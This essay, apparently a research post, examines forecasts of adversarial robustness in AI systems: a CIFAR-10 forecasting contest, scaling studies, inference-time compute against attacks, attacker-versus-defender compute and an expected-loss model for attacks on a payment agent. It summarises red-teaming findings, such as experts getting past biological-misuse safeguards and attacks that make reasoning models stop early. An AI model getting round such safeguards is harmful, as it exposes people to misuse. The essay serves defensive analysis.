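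The robustness result was also within the range forecasters had thought plausible, while the MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The first year's results are therefore much better evidence that people underestimated capability than that they overestimated robustness.

Weak incentives might explain some of the errors, since the average payout was about $80 per person for each benchmark over all four years. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast scores on MATH, and the score in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

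The forecasters did better on MATH in the second year but were 14 points too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had criticised the MMLU forecast when it was made, because combining the strengths of two existing models would have given 74.2%. His own forecasts were more accurate, with the results falling at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

### Where the robustness score stands now

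*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, puts the record accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at 75.28%, now less than nine points above the June 2022 score. The same classifier gets 93.6% of unaltered photographs right, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%. A company that switched from the ordinary classifier to the robust one would get about 13 times as many errors on unaltered photographs, and would still get about a quarter of attacked ones wrong.

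Robust classifiers are less accurate on ordinary images partly because robustness researchers tend to use older designs. Bunzel found that the accuracy of 98 robust classifiers on ordinary CIFAR-10 images averaged 12.0 percentage points below that of the best ordinary classifier, but only 7.6 points below that of ordinary classifiers with the same or a similar design.

The realistic ceiling on the score is also below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best classifier. From this small study, they estimated that people would classify only about 90% of attacked images correctly, because some alterations had changed what the picture looked like. One horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. A classifier that matched human accuracy would therefore score around 90%, and the record has risen 37% of the way from 66.6% to that level.

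One benchmark can't support a general conclusion about robustness. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny images, and the contest allowed only one kind of attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* lists many others, such as rotating an image or placing a patch on it, and cites evidence that protecting against one kind can weaken protection against another. Progress may also have been slow because researchers lost interest. None of the 98 classifiers that Bunzel compared dates from after 2024, and good researchers may now prefer to work on chatbots.

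Other image collections show a similar gap. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the average robust classifier gets 73.1% of ordinary images right and 46.7% of attacked ones, even though the attacker may alter each pixel only half as much. But these results all come from image classifiers facing small changes to pixels. Success rates for many prompt injections fell steeply during 2026, so robustness might have beaten the forecasts in a contest on those attacks. The contest supports forecasting capability and robustness separately, but it doesn't show that robustness always improves more slowly.

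### Forecasts since the contest

People have continued to underestimate capability. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

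Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's, but several were still far too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 94% by September. He predicted 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the same date, but AI had reached 53% a year early. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

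Todd says he erred because he put too much weight on the chance that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow down again, and because he misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Low scores tend to grow by multiplication, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise and expects two more points at each step will soon be far too low. Forecasts of attack success rates could go wrong in a similar way, because a fall from 1% to 0.1% looks tiny on a chart but means that attackers need ten times as many attempts.

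Forecasts have been more accurate over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with two other groups, reports that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. That error matters for robustness because models that are better at hacking also help attackers. Todd points out that forecasters were also mostly right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

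Forecasts of robustness are rarer and harder to score. The Metaculus question *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* concerns attackers who are not limited to small changes. In late 2024, the median answer of 77 forecasters was August 2026. They put a quarter of the probability on dates before the end of July 2024, which had already passed, so many of the forecasts were probably out of date. The median date has now passed too. Slightly altered photographs still fooled GPT-5.5 in about two-thirds of cases, and an unrestricted attacker could do at least as well.

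In 2023, FAR.AI researchers estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These estimates imply a 65% chance that it is eventually solved and, if it is, a 31% chance (20/65) that the solution comes before transformative AI.

The FAR.AI researchers use a weak definition of "solved" that rules out only catastrophic exploitation. Attackers could still always trick an AI system into giving them 10% more in a trade. They could even divert most of its resources for a while, provided the damage wasn't permanent and they eventually ran out of tricks. The CIFAR-10 record is therefore a poor guide to whether the problem is solved. A classifier that misread a quarter of attacked photographs could meet the definition if its application was harmless, and a system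 that resisted 99.9% of attacks could fail to meet it if the rest were catastrophic.

They saw two ways to solve it in time. Someone might have an insight that greatly improves robustness, or robustness might improve gradually alongside capability. Developers could also "overshoot", building a system more capable than they need and then giving up some of that capability to make it robust. One example of how much they might give up is the 2022 method with guaranteed answers for slightly altered photographs, which was 84% accurate on ordinary images, a level ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier. If making a system robust always set it back about four years, developers would have to wait that long for a robust version of each system, and a company racing competitors might not wait.

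Todd's results count against the 20% forecast, because if transformative AI also arrives sooner than people expected in 2023, there is less time to solve robustness first. The improvement in agents during 2026 counts in favour of the forecast. Neither comes with a calculation of how much the 20% should change. The 35% forecast for "never" cannot be confirmed at any date.

### Does a larger model resist attack better?

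Scaling studies offer another way to forecast robustness. Researchers train many models of different sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend it to models that nobody has built. Bartoldson and colleagues did this for attacked CIFAR-10 images, using networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. They trained the networks on up to 100 million artificial images, which they altered during training so that the networks would learn to resist attacks. Their formula is

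loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The loss measures errors on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the researchers estimate the other values from the results. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E. If α were 0.5, halving the first term would take four times as many parameters, and quartering it would take sixteen times as many. B and E are lower when the artificial images look more like real photographs.

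The formula helped at first by showing that earlier researchers had divided their computation badly between network size and training data. Bartoldson and colleagues divided it better and matched the previous record with 20% less training computation. With more computation, they reached 74%.

But the same formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and approach that level extremely slowly. Matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The study's record-setting network took a little over 10^21, so this would be nearly a billionfold increase. If researchers quadrupled their spending on computation every year and chips got no cheaper, reaching that scale would take about 15 years.

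That forecast assumes the training methods of 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will have to come from better algorithms and network designs, and after a breakthrough in either, the 15-year estimate would no longer apply. However, the record has risen by little more than one point since their paper.

The main evidence for language models comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), in which Howe and colleagues attacked models of many sizes on tasks such as detecting spam. Without training against attacks, larger models were not consistently more robust. With such training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, which suggests that size helps a model learn from attacks. But larger models also used more computation per example, so smaller models gained more robustness for the same total computation.

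This result helps explain why equally capable models can differ so much in robustness. In Anthropic's tests with web-browsing agents, the less capable Sonnet 5 was harder to attack than Opus 5 or Mythos 5, which would be unusual if size alone made models robust.

A model can also use more computation when it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI attacked its reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini while letting them reason for different lengths of time. On many tasks, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although OpenAI had not trained them against those attacks. Longer reasoning helped less when the rules for what to refuse were ambiguous, because an attacker could find a request that the rules arguably allowed. Some attacks worked by making the model stop reasoning early or use computation on something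 useless.

Newer results for pictures are less encouraging. Longer reasoning did not protect GPT-5.5 against photographs altered by Nie and colleagues. Perhaps longer reasoning helps a model detect that a request conflicts with its instructions but can't correct the model's initial misreading of a picture. If so, an assessor would need separate forecasts for attacks on a model's perception and attacks on its decisions.

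### Who gains more from extra computation

Attackers need much less computation than defenders. To train their best image classifier, Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million artificial images and made a ten-step attack on each, for a total of at least three billion steps. Their tests used 40 steps to attack an image, so someone could attack 75 million images before using as many steps as the training did. An attacker also needs to alter only the images that matter, out of all those the defender has to prepare for in advance.

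Howe and colleagues compared how much attackers and defenders gained from using more compute, and found that attackers gained more. Adding compute to an attack steadily raised its success rate, whether or not the model had been trained against attacks. When defenders used more compute for training, attackers could restore their success rate by increasing their own compute by a smaller proportion. But the attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and they think defenders might have the advantage in the long run.

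Even if an attacker's costs rise more slowly than the defender's spending, the increase can still be a lot of money. Suppose the cost of a successful attack rises with the square root of what the defender spends. A company that spends 100 times as much then makes an attack only 10 times as expensive. An increase from $1,000 to $10,000 would stop most amateurs but not a group that expects to steal millions. The company also pays once to protect all its customers, although an attacker who finds a method that works on every copy of the model also pays only once.

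Go gives evidence for both sides. Examining about 2,400 times as many positions per move gave KataGo only modest protection against the ring attack. But in the nine-round arms race, new attacks took far more computation to find than to defend against. A defender who can keep retraining may therefore have an advantage over an attacker who has to keep finding new weaknesses, although a single undiscovered weakness is enough for the defender to lose.

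On balance, attackers seem to gain more from extra computation when the model stays fixed, as it does after a developer releases it for download. A company that runs its own model can retrain it and usually has much more computation than its attackers.

The human effort needed to bypass safeguards has risen too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts took about ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for another model released six months later. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

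Those hours measure the effort of skilled people. They don't show how likely any one attempt is to succeed, how many attackers would give up after an hour, or how quickly an AI system could do the same work. At $200 an hour, the cost of an expert's time would rise from about $33 to $1,400, which would be a major obstacle for a bored teenager but a minor one for a state.

### Three trends in one forecast

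Suppose a company wants to forecast its losses from attacks on an AI agent that can make payments. It can calculate the expected loss as

expected loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success.

Suppose there are 1,000 attempts to attack a company's AI agent this year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs the company $100,000. The company expects ten successes and a loss of $1 million. Over the next few years, attempts grow fourfold as attacks become easier to automate. The success rate falls tenfold because the company buys more robust models. The loss per success grows fivefold because an agent that can complete longer tasks gets access to larger accounts. The expected annual loss doubles to $2 million (4 × 1/10 × 5 = 2), even though the agent is ten times as robust.

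| | This year | Later | Later, with a limit on payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Success rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Loss per success | $100,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss | $1 million | $2 million | $800,000 |

In the last column, the company limits what the agent can pay out, so the loss per successful attack only doubles and the expected loss falls by a fifth. The model and the attackers are the same in both later columns, so a forecast of robustness alone would be the same for both.

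A forecast based on capability alone could be wrong in either direction. One forecaster might reason that a more capable agent will attract more attackers and control more money. Attempts and losses per success together grow twentyfold, so this forecaster predicts a loss of $20 million, which is ten times too high because it leaves out the improvement in robustness. Another might assume that a more capable agent is harder to fool. If that forecaster correctly predicts the tenfold fall in the success rate but ignores the growth in attempts and losses per success, the predicted loss is $100,000, which is 20 times too low. A company relying on the first forecast might reject a useful agent, and one relying on the second might buy too little insurance.

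The company's losses also become less predictable. It now expects four successful attacks a year instead of ten, but each costs five times as much. If successes occur independently, the typical variation around the expected annual loss rises from about $316,000 to $1 million, so a few years with few successful attacks would be weak evidence that the forecast was too high.

The three trends also influence one another. If the success rate falls far enough, attackers may give up, and attempts will then grow less than fourfold. If a single success pays five times as much, more attackers may try. A company could allow for this by estimating how many attempts it would face at several success rates, but few have the records to do so.

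The success rate is the hardest number to forecast, because one new attack can undo years of improvement. Gray Swan's stronger attacker had a similar effect on Opus 5's good results in the coding tests. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that a new attack will return the success rate to 1% for a whole year. In such a year, 4,000 attempts would produce 40 successes and cost the company $20 million. The expected loss would be 0.9 × $2 million + 0.1 × $20 million, or $3.8 million, nearly twice the $2 million forecast by extending the trend.
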